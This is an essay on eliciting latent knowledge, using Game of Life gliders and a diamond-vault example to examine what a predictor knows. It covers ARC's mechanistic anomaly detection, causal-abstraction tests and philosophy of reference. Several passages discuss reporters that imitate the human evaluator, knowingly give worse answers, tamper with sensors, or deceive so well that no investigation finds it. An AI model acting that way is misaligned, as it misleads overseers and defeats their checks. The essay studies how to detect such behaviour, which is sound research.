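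For a single state, however, the test that takes the least computation is to output the right answer without looking at the state. Aaronson rules this out by requiring a method that works for a whole family of questions, but the same question belongs to many families. People find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can tell at once that it is. Aaronson concludes that someone knows the answer if she has a fast method for some family of questions and recognises that this question belongs to it. "Is the diamond in the vault?" belongs to the family of cases in which the camera works, where looking at the video is fast and reliable. It also belongs to a larger family that includes cases of tampering, where the video is not enough. To recognise that a case belongs to the easier family, the reporter would already have to know that nobody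 had tampered with the camera.

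## The view that it knows the facts its correct predictions depend on

A fact can be easy to extract from a system that doesn't use it. The readings on the hard drive of Flint's go-kart implied the shape of every turn, but they had no effect on how the kart drove. One can therefore ask why a predictor's forecasts are right, rather than how easily a fact can be extracted from it. On this view, if the forecasts are right because something in the computation keeps track of the diamond, the predictor knows about the diamond, even if it has no name for it.

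Christiano and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view, a list of seven criteria for judging whether a model "knew" that its answer was worse than another. They would treat a case that clearly meets all seven as strong evidence that the model knew, though they don't claim that knowledge requires all seven, and they admit that they can't test for the criteria in an arbitrary case.

Suppose a Life program predicts the readings of two sensors, each of which reports at every step whether one particular cell is live. Sensor B is 25 cells down and 25 cells to the right of sensor A. A glider is crossing A on its way to B, and someone asks whether there is a glider at A.

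| Criterion, in short | Does the Life program meet it? |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the world | Yes, unless the glider is about to hit something |
| The right and wrong answers are very different | Yes |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes, if people have noticed that B tends to fire after A |
| The model understands how people talk about the thing, and answers correctly where people can check | No, because the program has no language |
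| The best prediction depends on the thing | Yes, because without the glider B would not fire |
| A feature of the computation reliably tracks the thing, and this is why the model predicts well | Depends on what counts as a feature |
| In this particular case, the same feature makes the prediction better than it would be if the wrong answer were right | Depends on the same point |

The criterion about language is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because Christiano and colleagues apply their list to a model that can already answer questions, meaning a predictor together with a reporter. A human simulator understands how people talk about gliders, and the grid records where the gliders are. A Life program with a human simulator attached could therefore count as knowing about the glider, even though the reporter never searches the grid for the glider pattern. This fits their complaint that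 a system with a human simulator gives answers it knows to be worse.

### Whether five cells make a feature

Christiano and colleagues do not define "feature". If a feature has to be a component of the program, such as a variable, the Life program has none for gliders. If it can be any function of the program's state, the program has a glider feature that outputs 1 when a patch of the grid matches one of the glider's 16 forms and 0 otherwise. The narrow definition is hard to defend for trained networks, because researchers often find a fact in the combined activity of many units rather than in any single unit. A group of five cells is at least as good a candidate for a feature as such a combination.

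The feature must also explain why the model predicts well. If somebody erased the glider's five cells from the program's memory, the program would stop predicting that B will fire. A sceptic can reply that the program predicts well only because each cell in its memory matches a cell in the world, and that the match between gliders adds nothing to this explanation. No experiment could settle this, because breaking the program's match with the glider always breaks its match with at least one cell.

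Citing the glider does add something when we want to explain a regularity rather than a single forecast. Across thousands of different starting grids, B fires 100 steps after A. A list of cells for each grid would explain each case separately, but most of the cases have a glider in common.

This also separates the glider from the two primes on the slip of paper, which the counterfactual tests alone don't do. If the primes had been different, the digits on the slip would have been different too, and the forecast of the video would have been wrong. Some function of the simulation's state also tracks the primes perfectly. But the digits alone explain why the simulation correctly predicts how the slip looks. The primes would matter if, say, somebody always typed the two factors into a keypad on camera an hour after a number appeared. Explaining why the forecasts of the keypad are correct would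 then require mentioning factors. A defender of the view can therefore say that a simulation knows the primes in a vault with the keypad but not in one without it. The defender can also dismiss nearly all of the 10¹⁵⁴ kinds definable from nine cells, since they explain no regularity in what the sensors show.

The criterion about the particular case is hardest to meet when the owner most needs it. If the thief's fake looks exactly like the diamond on camera, the forecast would have been just as accurate with the real diamond on the pedestal, so tracking the swap doesn't improve the prediction of that video. If glass and diamond differ by even a few pixels, tracking the swap helps a predictor that gets those pixels right. For a pixel-perfect fake, Christiano and colleagues can only rely on their statement that the criteria are not necessary.

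### Finding a glider without a description of one

In later work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to turn "why the predictions are right" into something a computer can search for. *Finding gliders in the game of life* imagines scientists who see only the two sensors, A and B, and know nothing about cells or the rule. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, so they guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider.

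The scientists then train a model to generate sensor readings, and it reproduces the unexpected pattern. Internally, the model randomly fills a large grid with 10% of the cells live, runs the Game of Life for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the two sensors would report. They want to find whatever in this computation corresponds to their glider.

They look for a heuristic argument that the pattern should be common. Such an argument is looser than a proof. The person making it treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, then corrects the estimate. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC researcher Mark Xu discusses the attempt to formalise this kind of reasoning. ARC hopes this will let it define an anomaly in a network's workings mathematically.

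The crudest argument assumes that every cell is independent at every step. At the start, a cell has exactly three live neighbours with probability 3.3%, and is live with exactly two live neighbours with probability 1.5%. About 4.8% of cells should therefore be live at step 1. This is correct because the starting cells are independent. The same calculation gives about 0.7% at step 2 and 0.003% at step 3, but real grids empty much more slowly because live cells cluster together and some settle into stable debris, known as ash. The argument also implies that the two sensors are independent, so it doesn't explain the pattern.

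A better argument adds a chain of events:

1. The starting grid happens to contain the five live cells of a glider on the diagonal through A and B.
2. Nothing gets in the glider's way.
3. The rule then carries the glider over A and, 100 steps later, over B.

ARC estimates that a glider starts at a given cell with a probability of about 0.004%, and uses the same figure for how often the pattern should occur per step. The post doesn't include the calculation, but the figure is easy to reproduce. Four of the glider's 16 forms travel down and to the right, and each needs five live cells, so the probability is 4 × 0.1⁵ = 0.004%.

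This leaves out the cells that must be dead. It also counts only one starting cell per step, although any of the five live cells in any of a glider's four forms can make A fire. That gives 20 possible gliders for each step, and each also makes B fire 100 steps later.

| Cells that the estimate requires | Chance that a suitable glider starts at a given cell | Rate of the pattern per step |
|---|---|---|
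| Five live cells | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| The same, plus the four dead cells in the three-by-three square | 0.0026% | 0.013% |
| The same, plus the border of 16 dead cells | 0.0005% | 0.0024% |

ARC's two simplifications nearly cancel out. Correcting both gives a rate of 0.0024%, still 24 times what independent sensors would produce. Debris on the glider's path would lower this rate, and gliders that form later would raise it. The corrected rate is below the 0.01% that the scientists observe, but ARC made up the observed rates for illustration.

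When B fires 100 steps after A in a new case, the scientists check the grid that the model generated for it. If the five cells were there at the start and the path was clear, they attribute the pattern to a glider. Otherwise, they attribute it to coincidence or something else.

The argument replaces the definition missing from `convert_pattern`, since nobody had to describe a glider in advance. A person could read this argument and recognise the five-cell pattern, but nobody could follow such an argument about a network with trillions of parameters, so ARC wants the check to run automatically. That requires a general way to measure how far an argument covers a particular case, and ARC is only tentatively optimistic that one exists.

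The method gives a fairly good answer to the objection that the glider comes from the translator rather than the model. The scientists supply the regularity they want explained, which they can state entirely in terms of sensor readings. The model supplies the pattern of cells.

### Coincidences, guns and special cases

A realistic argument would give several reasons for the pattern. The post imagines one with three:

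| Reason why B fires 100 steps after A | Rate per step |
|---|---|
| A glider travels from A to B | 0.004% |
| Both sensors fire by coincidence | 0.0001% |
| An "acorn", a small pattern that keeps growing for a long time, appears between the sensors and sets off both | 0.000001% |

If the scientists accept every case this argument covers, they will mistake coincidences and acorns for gliders. Coincidences are fairly easy to exclude because they add nothing to the correlation between the sensors, so the scientists can ask for an explanation of the correlation rather than of the firings. Acorns do add to the correlation, but on these figures they account for only about 0.025% of it.

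ARC therefore requires an argument to explain at least a set share of the correlation in the training data, for example 99.9%. An argument that leaves out acorns can still meet this threshold. For each new case, the scientists search for an argument that meets the threshold but does not cover the case. If they find one, they flag the case as possibly not a glider. They always flag a case caused by an acorn, because the argument without acorns meets the threshold and does not cover that case.

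ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this approach to the diamond in the vault. If an argument explains why the diamond normally stays visible but does not cover the new forecast, the owner has reason to suspect a trick, even if nobody can say what the trick is.

This makes the method good at detecting unusual cases, including harmless ones. If a glider gun, a configuration that keeps emitting gliders, formed by chance and fired gliders over A and B, people would say that gliders had caused the pattern. But the argument begins with a glider in the starting grid, so it doesn't cover a glider that a gun made later, and the method flags the case. Adding guns to the training data would help, but that may not be possible, because guns might occur only in worlds with complex AI systems that could also tamper with the sensors.

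ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two firings. An argument would now have to explain the correlation in the training data and also why each sensor fired in the new case. To explain the correlation, it has to include the claim that a glider that crosses A and meets no debris will reach B. To explain why B fired in the new case, it has to establish that a glider did cross A and met no debris. Together these two claims cover the new case, wherever the glider came from. If two unrelated gliders had set off the sensors, an argument could explain each firing separately without connecting them. But a correlation holds across many cases, and ARC is not sure what it means to explain one in a single case, or whether the proposal works.

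Arguments that exclude irrelevant special cases threaten the whole method. In any large starting grid, one can find four live cells that have nothing to do with the glider. If a new case has such a grid, its four cells are all live in only 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of starting grids. An argument restricted to the other grids still explains about 99.99% of the correlation, which passes the threshold, but it doesn't cover the new case. The method would therefore flag every glider. ARC hopes to prevent this with a rule that if an argument never uses its assumption about the four cells, it also covers cases where the assumption is false. Alternatively, one could start with a single argument and allow only parts of it, which should not include irrelevant assumptions. Both approaches need a precise account of what it means for an argument to use an assumption.

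The method also changes what the reporter would report. In an appendix about strawberries, ARC says that an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as one, because the usual explanation for why strawberry properties occur together does not cover a copying machine. This is an advantage in the vault example. If a thief swaps the diamond for a matching real one, a test of the crystal lattice misses the swap, but a test of causes should flag it, since the pedestal looks unchanged only because the thief chose a matching stone.

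### What ARC has reported since

Gliders in Life were an easy case because the argument took a few lines. Most of ARC's later work concerns whether such arguments exist for neural networks and how to find them.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a shift in 2025 to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at estimating what a network will output. In the glider example, if the pattern occurs at a rate of 0.0024% per step, seeing a hundred examples would take about 4,600 runs of the grid, and the estimate would still be off by about 10%. The argument above gave a rough figure with a few multiplications and no runs. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a method estimates the average output of a simple type of network without running it, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling. But these networks have random weights and have not learned anything.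 ARC calls the result part of the "base case" of an argument that would eventually have to cover training. ARC has also launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve the estimates.

Small trained networks have turned out to be difficult to understand. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, discusses models with dozens to hundreds of parameters that do tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The limited goal he proposes for understanding such a model is to estimate its loss by deduction at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation, but even this can be surprisingly hard.

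In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he returned to lead ARC and describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In replies to comments, he says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

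ARC has recently paid little attention to the part of its programme that bears most directly on gliders and diamonds. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. Christiano still believes that explanations will let people refer to the causes of regularities, but says ARC has not spent much time on this lately because finding any explanation at all is probably the bottleneck. The glider post therefore remains a worked example of the method, without a test on a trained model.

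Christiano's replies also clarify that an explanation could depend on the diamond without having any term for it. Suppose, for comparison, that a chess program sometimes doesn't try to win. ARC's method would never output "the program is not trying", but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would drop in those games, because trying is part of the mechanism that produces wins. He concedes that this approach fails when an AI system deceives people so well that no investigation would find anything wrong. People would then need a way to refer to the causes behind their observations, which is the same difficulty as the perfect fake.

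### Swapping one glider for another

Other researchers test whether a computation uses a high-level variable by changing part of the computation and observing the effect. These tests rest on the theory of causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern (2019) set out in *Abstracting Causal Models*. The theory compares a detailed causal model with a simpler one, using a translation that maps each detailed state to a high-level state. One can make a change in the detailed model, run it and translate the result, or make the corresponding change in the simpler model and run that. The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both procedures give the same result for every change on an agreed list.

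Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this into an experiment. They run a network on two inputs, the base and the source. They then take the activity that is supposed to hold a certain variable in the source run and copy it into the base run. If the network uses that variable, its output should change as the high-level model predicts.

One can do the same on the Life grid. Here are a glider that travels down and to the right, and one that travels down and to the left:

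```
base       source

. # .      . # .
. . #      # . .
# # #      # # #
```

Each sits in the same place on its own grid, with sensor A under the bottom right cell. Sensor B is 25 cells down and 25 to the right of A, as before, and a new sensor C is 25 down and 25 to the left. The base grid, but not the source grid, also has a block, a two-by-two square of live cells that never changes, far away on a fourth sensor, D.

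The high-level model has one variable for the glider's position, one for its direction and one for whether the block is there. Copying the glider's patch from the source into the base should change only the direction. The model therefore predicts that C will fire at step 100 instead of B, and that D will keep firing. Running the grid gives exactly that:

| Run | B at step 100 | C at step 100 | D at step 100 |
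|---|---|---|---|
| Base | live | dead | live |
| Source | dead | live | dead |
| Base with the source's glider | dead | live | live |

The swap changes only two cells, and the result matches neither of the original runs. By this test, the plain program has a variable for the glider's direction, stored in the arrangement of a few cells. The go-kart's hard drive fails the same test, because swapping its recordings would not change how the kart drives.

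The test depends on which changes are permitted. Erasing the top cell of the base glider turns the other four into a motionless ring of six cells within three steps, and neither B nor C ever fires. The high-level model has no corresponding change, since it allows a glider to point in another direction but not to lose a cell. Someone therefore has to decide that a fair test can swap whole gliders but not erase single cells.

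Passing the test also means less for an exact simulation than for a trained network. A network might have reached the right answers another way, so a successful swap is informative. The Life program's cells change exactly as the world's cells do, so the program will pass for any high-level model that is true of the world.

The simulation passes the test even for the primes. If we replace the ink on the simulated slip with ink that shows the product of two other primes, the predicted video changes just as it would in a model with a variable for the primes. Translating the ink into the primes requires factoring a 617-digit number, but the test doesn't limit how much computation the translation can use. Some limit is necessary, because the test has been proven to be trivial if the translation can be any function. ARC's approach has an advantage here, because an argument for why the forecast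 of the slip is correct need not mention the primes.

### A formal definition of belief

The criteria of Christiano and colleagues are informal, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set out to make the problem precise. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a network of variables much like the Bayes nets in the SmartVault example, with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for what training rewards. One such model describes the environment as it really is, and another describes it as the agent takes it to be. For a question about a variable *Y*, the answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible value *y*′,

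Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | what the agent observes),

where both probabilities come from the agent's own model. An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes, he is honest but not truthful.

The definition assumes that the agent's model has the same variables as the environment. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside, and they wonder what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. The definition compares probabilities for the values of *Y*. If *Y* is "there is a glider at A", a Life program whose model contains only cells has no such probabilities, so it neither meets the definition nor violates it.

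One could add a variable for the glider to the program's model and define it as a function of the cells. The probabilities of the cells then determine its probabilities. For a program with a single grid, the right answer has probability 1. In the earlier example with three histories, "yes" and "no" each have probability 0.5, so both answers are honest. But if one added a variable for the primes in the same way, the simulation would believe the right primes with certainty. Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make the best possible use of their models, so the difficulty of factoring makes no difference. With this repair, their definition becomes a version of Stalnaker's account and has the same problem of omniscience.

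Friedl and colleagues also use a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that seems to support the view that good predictions require knowledge of what they depend on. For almost all environments that satisfy certain conditions, an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under every change of circumstances must have a model close to the environment's true causal structure. But the theorem takes a set of variables as given. If we describe the Life world in cells, it implies that the agent has learned how cells affect one another. If we use gliders instead, it implies that the agent has learned about gliders, so the theorem cannot show which description the agent itself uses.

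Their main theorems show that human simulators remain a problem even when everyone shares the same variables. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will copy the evaluator. Even without mistakes in training, a method that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce one that copies the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. The impossibility result covers only methods that depend solely on the agent's behaviour, so it does not rule out a method that examines why the predictions are correct, as ARC hopes to do.

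## Whether the atoms settle what is a diamond and what is a theft

All four views concern facts that the simulation's state settles, and they differ on whether that is enough for the simulation to know them. A grid of cells settles whether there is a glider at (4, 10), but it is less clear that the atoms in a vault settle whether somebody has stolen the diamond. If they don't, the state contains no answer for a reporter to find.

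### Two rooms alike atom for atom

One can test this with supervenience. Write *s*(*w*) for the state of the simulated scene in a possible world *w*, and *h*(*w*) for the answer to a high-level question about that world. The answer supervenes on the scene if

*h*(*w*₁) = *h*(*w*₂) whenever *s*(*w*₁) = *s*(*w*₂).

If worlds with the same state always have the same answer, some function maps every state to the right answer. That function is the translation Christiano and colleagues assume exists, though it may be too long or too slow for anyone to use. If the condition fails, two worlds share a state but differ in the answer, and no reporter that reads only the state can be right about both.

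"There is a diamond lattice on the pedestal" passes the test, because if it is true of one room, it is true of any room with the same atoms in the same places. "There is a mined diamond on the pedestal" fails, since a perfect copy made in a laboratory would have the same arrangement of atoms. "This is the stone that was here yesterday" fails for the same reason. When the owner asks whether the diamond is still there, she could mean the lattice or her particular stone, and a snapshot of the room settles only whether the lattice is there.

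Theft depends on even more. Suppose a woman walks into the vault, picks up the diamond and carries it out. In an office 300 kilometres away, her lawyer and the seller have been negotiating a contract that makes the diamond hers as soon as the seller signs. In one version of the story, he signs half a millisecond before she picks it up. In the other, he changes his mind and doesn't sign. Light takes a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres, so nothing in the vault, including her brain, can yet reflect the difference. When she picks up the diamond, the vault is the same atom for atom in both versions, but the diamond belongs to her in one and to the seller in the other.

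Under the Theft Act 1968, which applies in England and Wales, a thief dishonestly appropriates property belonging to another, intending to deprive the other of it permanently. If the seller has signed, the woman has taken her own property, and at most she has attempted a theft. Here is what a reporter would need for each of several questions about the stone:

| Question | What settles the answer |
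|---|---|
| Is there a diamond lattice on the pedestal? | The atoms there now |
| Is it the same stone as yesterday? | What has happened to the stone since yesterday |
| Did the woman mean to keep it? | Her brain, and perhaps her past and surroundings |
| Whose is it? | Contracts, gifts and inheritances, most of them made elsewhere |
| Was it theft? | The history of the removal, her intentions, the ownership and the law in force |

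Settling who owns the diamond can alone require a very large simulation. The seller could normally sell only what he owned, so ownership may depend on who sold him the stone, and on earlier sales all the way back to the mine. It also depends on the law in force, and so on what legislators and judges have done and on people continuing to treat their decisions as law.

Enlarging the simulation also doesn't recover a past that the program has overwritten. In the Game of Life, an isolated live cell dies, so a grid with a glider and one distant live cell becomes identical, after one step, to a grid that started with the glider alone. No amount of work on the later grid will show which came before. Simulations of atoms usually follow Newton's laws, which can be run backwards, but rounding errors and anything that crosses the edge of the simulated region soon spoil the reconstruction. The program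 must therefore keep a record if a reporter has to answer questions about the past.

If a predictor's state covers only the vault, a reporter can at best give a probability of theft, such as 0.95 if 95% of the situations compatible with the state are thefts. If the owner wants a definite yes or no, "I cannot tell" is honest on all four views of knowledge, because the state doesn't settle whether there was a theft. But a predictor that forecasts the vault's camera for the next day may need to track more than the vault. If police will examine the pedestal after a theft but not after a sale, a good forecast depends on what happened in the office.

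### What the owner's word refers to

Even the question about the lattice depends on the world outside when somebody asks it in ordinary words. Hilary Putnam made the general point in the 1970s with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew what water was made of, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had the same things going through their heads when they asked for "water". Putnam held that the person on Earth was asking for H₂O and her double for XYZ, because each used the word for the liquid around her.

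A gemstone makes a cleaner example than water, since people's bodies are mostly water and so the doubles could not match exactly. Suppose jewellers on the twin planet have always used "diamond" for silicon carbide, a hard, clear crystal that jewellers on Earth sell as moissanite. Each planet has a vault with a carbon stone in it, and the two vaults are alike atom for atom. In each, an owner who knows no chemistry asks whether the stone is a diamond. The answer is yes on Earth and no on the twin planet.

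How much of the outside world matters also depends on how the speaker uses the word. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) compare the astronomer Leverrier with his wife. He uses "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus. She knows only that it is something in the sky that her husband is looking for, so we need to know what he means by the word to work out what she means. An owner who relies on jewellers to say what counts as a diamond is in the same position as the wife. A reporter that learned "diamond" from people on Earth would use the word as they do, but that usage would come from its training, since the simulated vault does not contain it.

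### Deducing the rest from physics

A simulation of the whole world would include the office, the courts and the jewellers. We could then ask whether a perfect reasoner could work out every high-level fact from the physical description alone.

For ordinary truths about nature, such as where there is water, Chalmers and Jackson argue that a perfect reasoner could, if she also had the relevant concepts and three further kinds of information. They give each part of the description a letter:

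- *P* contains all the truths of microphysics, including the laws and the position, velocity and mass of every particle.
- *Q* contains all the truths about what conscious experiences are like for those who have them.
- *T* states that the world contains nothing beyond what *P* and *Q* imply.
- *I* tells the reasoner who she is and what time it is now, like a "you are here" marker on a map.

The marker is needed for cases like Twin Earth. A reasoner with a map of a universe that contains both planets can't tell which liquid she calls "water" until she locates herself on the map. *Q* is included because people apply many concepts, such as "red", "hot" and probably "water", partly by how things look or feel.

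Chalmers and Jackson argue in two steps. First, the positions and masses of the particles imply the shape, composition and motion of larger things, which they regard as only a change of scale. From this and *Q*, the reasoner also gets information about how those things would appear to people. Second, she uses all this to decide whether something is water. In everyday life, an illusion, a hidden difference in composition or a mistake about the past might mislead her, but the description rules out each of these errors. Chalmers and Jackson can find no other way she could be wrong.

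In *The Ground Between the Gaps*, Schaffer (2017) makes a similar distinction between the step from atoms to an H₂O molecule and the conceptual step from H₂O to water, and focuses on the first. He divides such an explanation into a ground, the thing it grounds and a principle connecting the two. For the diamond, the ground would be the atoms, the thing grounded would be the crystal, and the principle would be that atoms arranged in this way make up a crystal. Chalmers and Jackson consider a similar worry about whether the mass of a whole must be the sum of the masses of its parts, and reply that anyone who doubts this can add the principle to *P*.

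They do not think the conceptual step requires a definition. Suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most people who understand the word "know" judge that he doesn't know it. They can judge this even though four decades of attempts failed to produce an accepted definition of knowledge. If the same is true of diamonds, somebody with the concept could recognise one from a full description of the atoms without writing the definition that `convert_pattern` leaves blank.

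Chalmers and Jackson imagine a person with a "virtual world" machine. A supercomputer holds *P* and works out the large-scale structure of any region, and a virtual reality device reproduces the experiences in *Q*. The person can examine any part of this world and so could find out where the water is. The machine is much like a simulation of the vault with an excellent display, and the person supplies the concept of water.

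This argument doesn't cover theft, because it leaves out psychological, social and evaluative truths. In a note, Chalmers and Jackson say that truths involving social concepts such as money may depend on truths about what people believe and want. They hold that *P*, *Q*, *T* and *I* imply those truths too, but don't argue for it there. They suggest that, if not, one could add truths about people's minds to the description. Chalmers later defended a much wider claim in *Constructing the World* (2012), that an ideal reasoner could work out all other truths from a limited set of basic ones.

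### The case against deduction

Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that truths about water and life follow from microphysics by reasoning alone. They do not deny that water is physical or that physics can explain it. Their position is compatible with Stalnaker's account of belief, discussed earlier, because one fact can hold in every possible world where another does even if no amount of reasoning would reveal the connection.

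Block and Stalnaker describe a woman who does not know how water boils, or even that it consists of molecules. Even with a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling water, she can't deduce that H₂O is boiling, because for all she knows, she lives on a planet like Twin Earth. She would first have to learn that the theory is true of the liquid around her, which takes experience. Chalmers and Jackson answer that the indexical information, *I*, supplies what she is missing.

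Another objection is that there could be "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does when something is hot. The physics would be the same with or without it, so physics alone can't establish that heat is nothing but molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson reply that *T*, the claim that there is nothing else, excludes ghost heat. Block and Stalnaker anticipate this reply and object that *T* is not a truth of microphysics. They are right, but this doesn't damage the argument, because Chalmers and Jackson never claimed that physics alone would be enough.

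A harder objection, from Block and Stalnaker, is that our judgments about imaginary cases rest partly on experience. They argue that when people decide from the armchair what they would call "water" if chemistry had turned out differently, they rely on theories and habits of reasoning absorbed from a scientific culture, such as a preference for simple explanations. Chalmers and Jackson reply that people can also judge what would count as water in a world that is not simple. The belief that the world is simple would be false there, so it can't justify the judgment, though it may have helped to shape the concept. This reply is good for worlds fairly like ours but weaker for very strange ones, where, as Chalmers and Jackson concede in a note, some of our concepts may have no definite application.

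The two sides also disagree about jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, both of which people decided were jade. Block and Stalnaker think that knowing the language does not always tell people what to say in such cases, so they have to decide using considerations like simplicity and continuity with past usage. Chalmers and Jackson think that people were applying conditions already implicit in their concept, though they allow that in other cases a concept may not settle the question until people refine it. Polger says in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction* that the dispute matters partly because some arguments that consciousness is not physical rely on contrasting it with cases like water.

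Chalmers and Jackson's position implies that a predictor with the physics but not the concept of a diamond needs only the concept, and no further facts about the world, provided that its physics covers enough of the world and it has the other parts of the description. But they allow their reasoner unlimited memory and time, enough to factor the number on the slip of paper, so their argument doesn't show that a real reporter could finish the work. On Block and Stalnaker's position, the reporter needs not only physics and definitions but also background knowledge about how people extend their words to new discoveries.

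In practice, training on labelled examples would give a reporter some of both, so the difference would show up mainly in unusual cases. Suppose the stone in the vault turns out to be hexagonal diamond, a rarer form in which the carbon atoms are stacked differently, and the owner has never heard of it. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, either her concept already covers it or there is no definite answer yet. If Block and Stalnaker are right, the reporter would have to work out what people could reasonably call the stone once they knew all about it. That requires a model of people, but a human simulator uses such a model to work out what they would conclude from the video instead.

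### Border cases and causal history

Christiano and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by restricting the questions a reporter has to answer. Their aim, which they call "narrow" elicitation, covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. Their example of a clear robbery is someone quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original.

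The case is less clear if a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over thirty years, which for a one-carat stone means about ten trillion atoms a second. The stone would pass the lattice test throughout. After fifteen years, half the original atoms would be gone, and any rule for exactly when the owner had lost her diamond would be arbitrary.

They set such cases aside because they are looking for plain failures. They also think the narrow version may be enough for safety. If things are going well, people are obviously alive and healthy, so if this becomes a borderline question, something has already gone wrong.

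They ask why an object looks as it does, instead of what it is. If somebody had replaced the chair in their example piece by piece instead of all at once, people could disagree about whether it was still the same chair. But it would still look the same only because somebody chose matching pieces. The same question works for the diamond with replaced atoms. A reporter doesn't need to decide whether the owner still has her stone, as long as it doesn't tell her that the stone has simply been sitting there.

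When an AI has made a strawberry from scratch, Christiano and colleagues trace its history further back. People may disagree about which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but they can ask whether somebody picked it from a strawberry plant. An AI might have made the plant too, so they can ask whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on, until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, which everyone agrees was a strawberry plant.

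Asking about causes helps even when people's concept comes from a false theory. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because a virus spread among them, they would like the AI to say that there was miasma, because the virus causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. The AI should not blame miasma if a poisoner obtained the guest list and made all the guests ill. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and would not count a mistake about miasma as a clear failure.

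The reporter doesn't have to explain an unusual history in detail. It may say that something happened for reasons the owner can't understand, or even by chance, as long as it doesn't give the normal explanation when that explanation is false. This keeps the task manageable, but the reporter then doesn't have to distinguish random noise from a clever plan that people can't understand. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose to deal with subtle manipulation by other means.

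Questions about causes still require a record of the past, and even a full record of the stone's movements doesn't settle whether its removal was theft. In both versions of the contract story, the pedestal is empty because the woman carried the diamond out, and a reporter that tracks only the vault can report that correctly. The owner would still have to find out whether the seller signed to know whether to call the police.

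## Whether the translation finds the knowledge or supplies it

If the atoms determine whether the diamond is there, some function maps the simulation's state to the right answer, but just as many functions map it to the wrong one. For example, a five-by-five patch of cells in the Game of Life has 33.6 million possible arrangements. Of all the functions that assign a yes or no to each arrangement to indicate whether it contains a glider, exactly half return "yes" for the empty patch.

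If the translation can be any function, labelled examples don't help determine the answer for unlabelled arrangements. Suppose people correctly label a million arrangements. For any one of the other 32.6 million, half of the functions that fit all the labels return yes and half return no.

Something besides the labels must therefore pick out the right function, and Christiano and colleagues admit they cannot specify in general what that is. If people alone choose the function, a critic can say that the translation supplies the knowledge it is supposed to find.

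### Reading a program into a rock

An extreme version of this criticism comes up in philosophical debates about what it takes for an object to run a program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

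The trick also works for a glider. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at five successive seconds, *r*₀ to *r*₄, are all different. One dictionary pairs *r*₀ with the glider at step 0, *r*₁ with the glider at step 1, and so on. Under this dictionary, the rock goes through the glider's grids in order. Another dictionary pairs all five states with an empty grid, which also obeys the rule of Life, since an empty grid stays empty.

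David Chalmers replied that a physical system really implements a computation only if it would also have followed that computation in other circumstances. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates this with multiplication. A physical process that multiplies must reliably give the right product for other inputs too, so pairing one run of it with "3 × 3 = 9" is not enough. The rock fails this requirement. If somebody erases one cell of the glider in a Life program's memory, the program then calculates what the remaining four cells do, but the rock's dictionary has no entry for that case. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly replies that renaming a wall's states after the fact does not make the wall produce different outputs for different inputs.

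Chalmers himself found the requirement too weak. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he showed that an object with a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any automaton that takes no input. The dial records which state the automaton started in and the clock records how long it has run, so a large enough dictionary can pair every combination with the right state. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have several components. Each must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this response compelling and reformulate it using the theory of causal abstraction, on which the test of swapping one glider for another is based.

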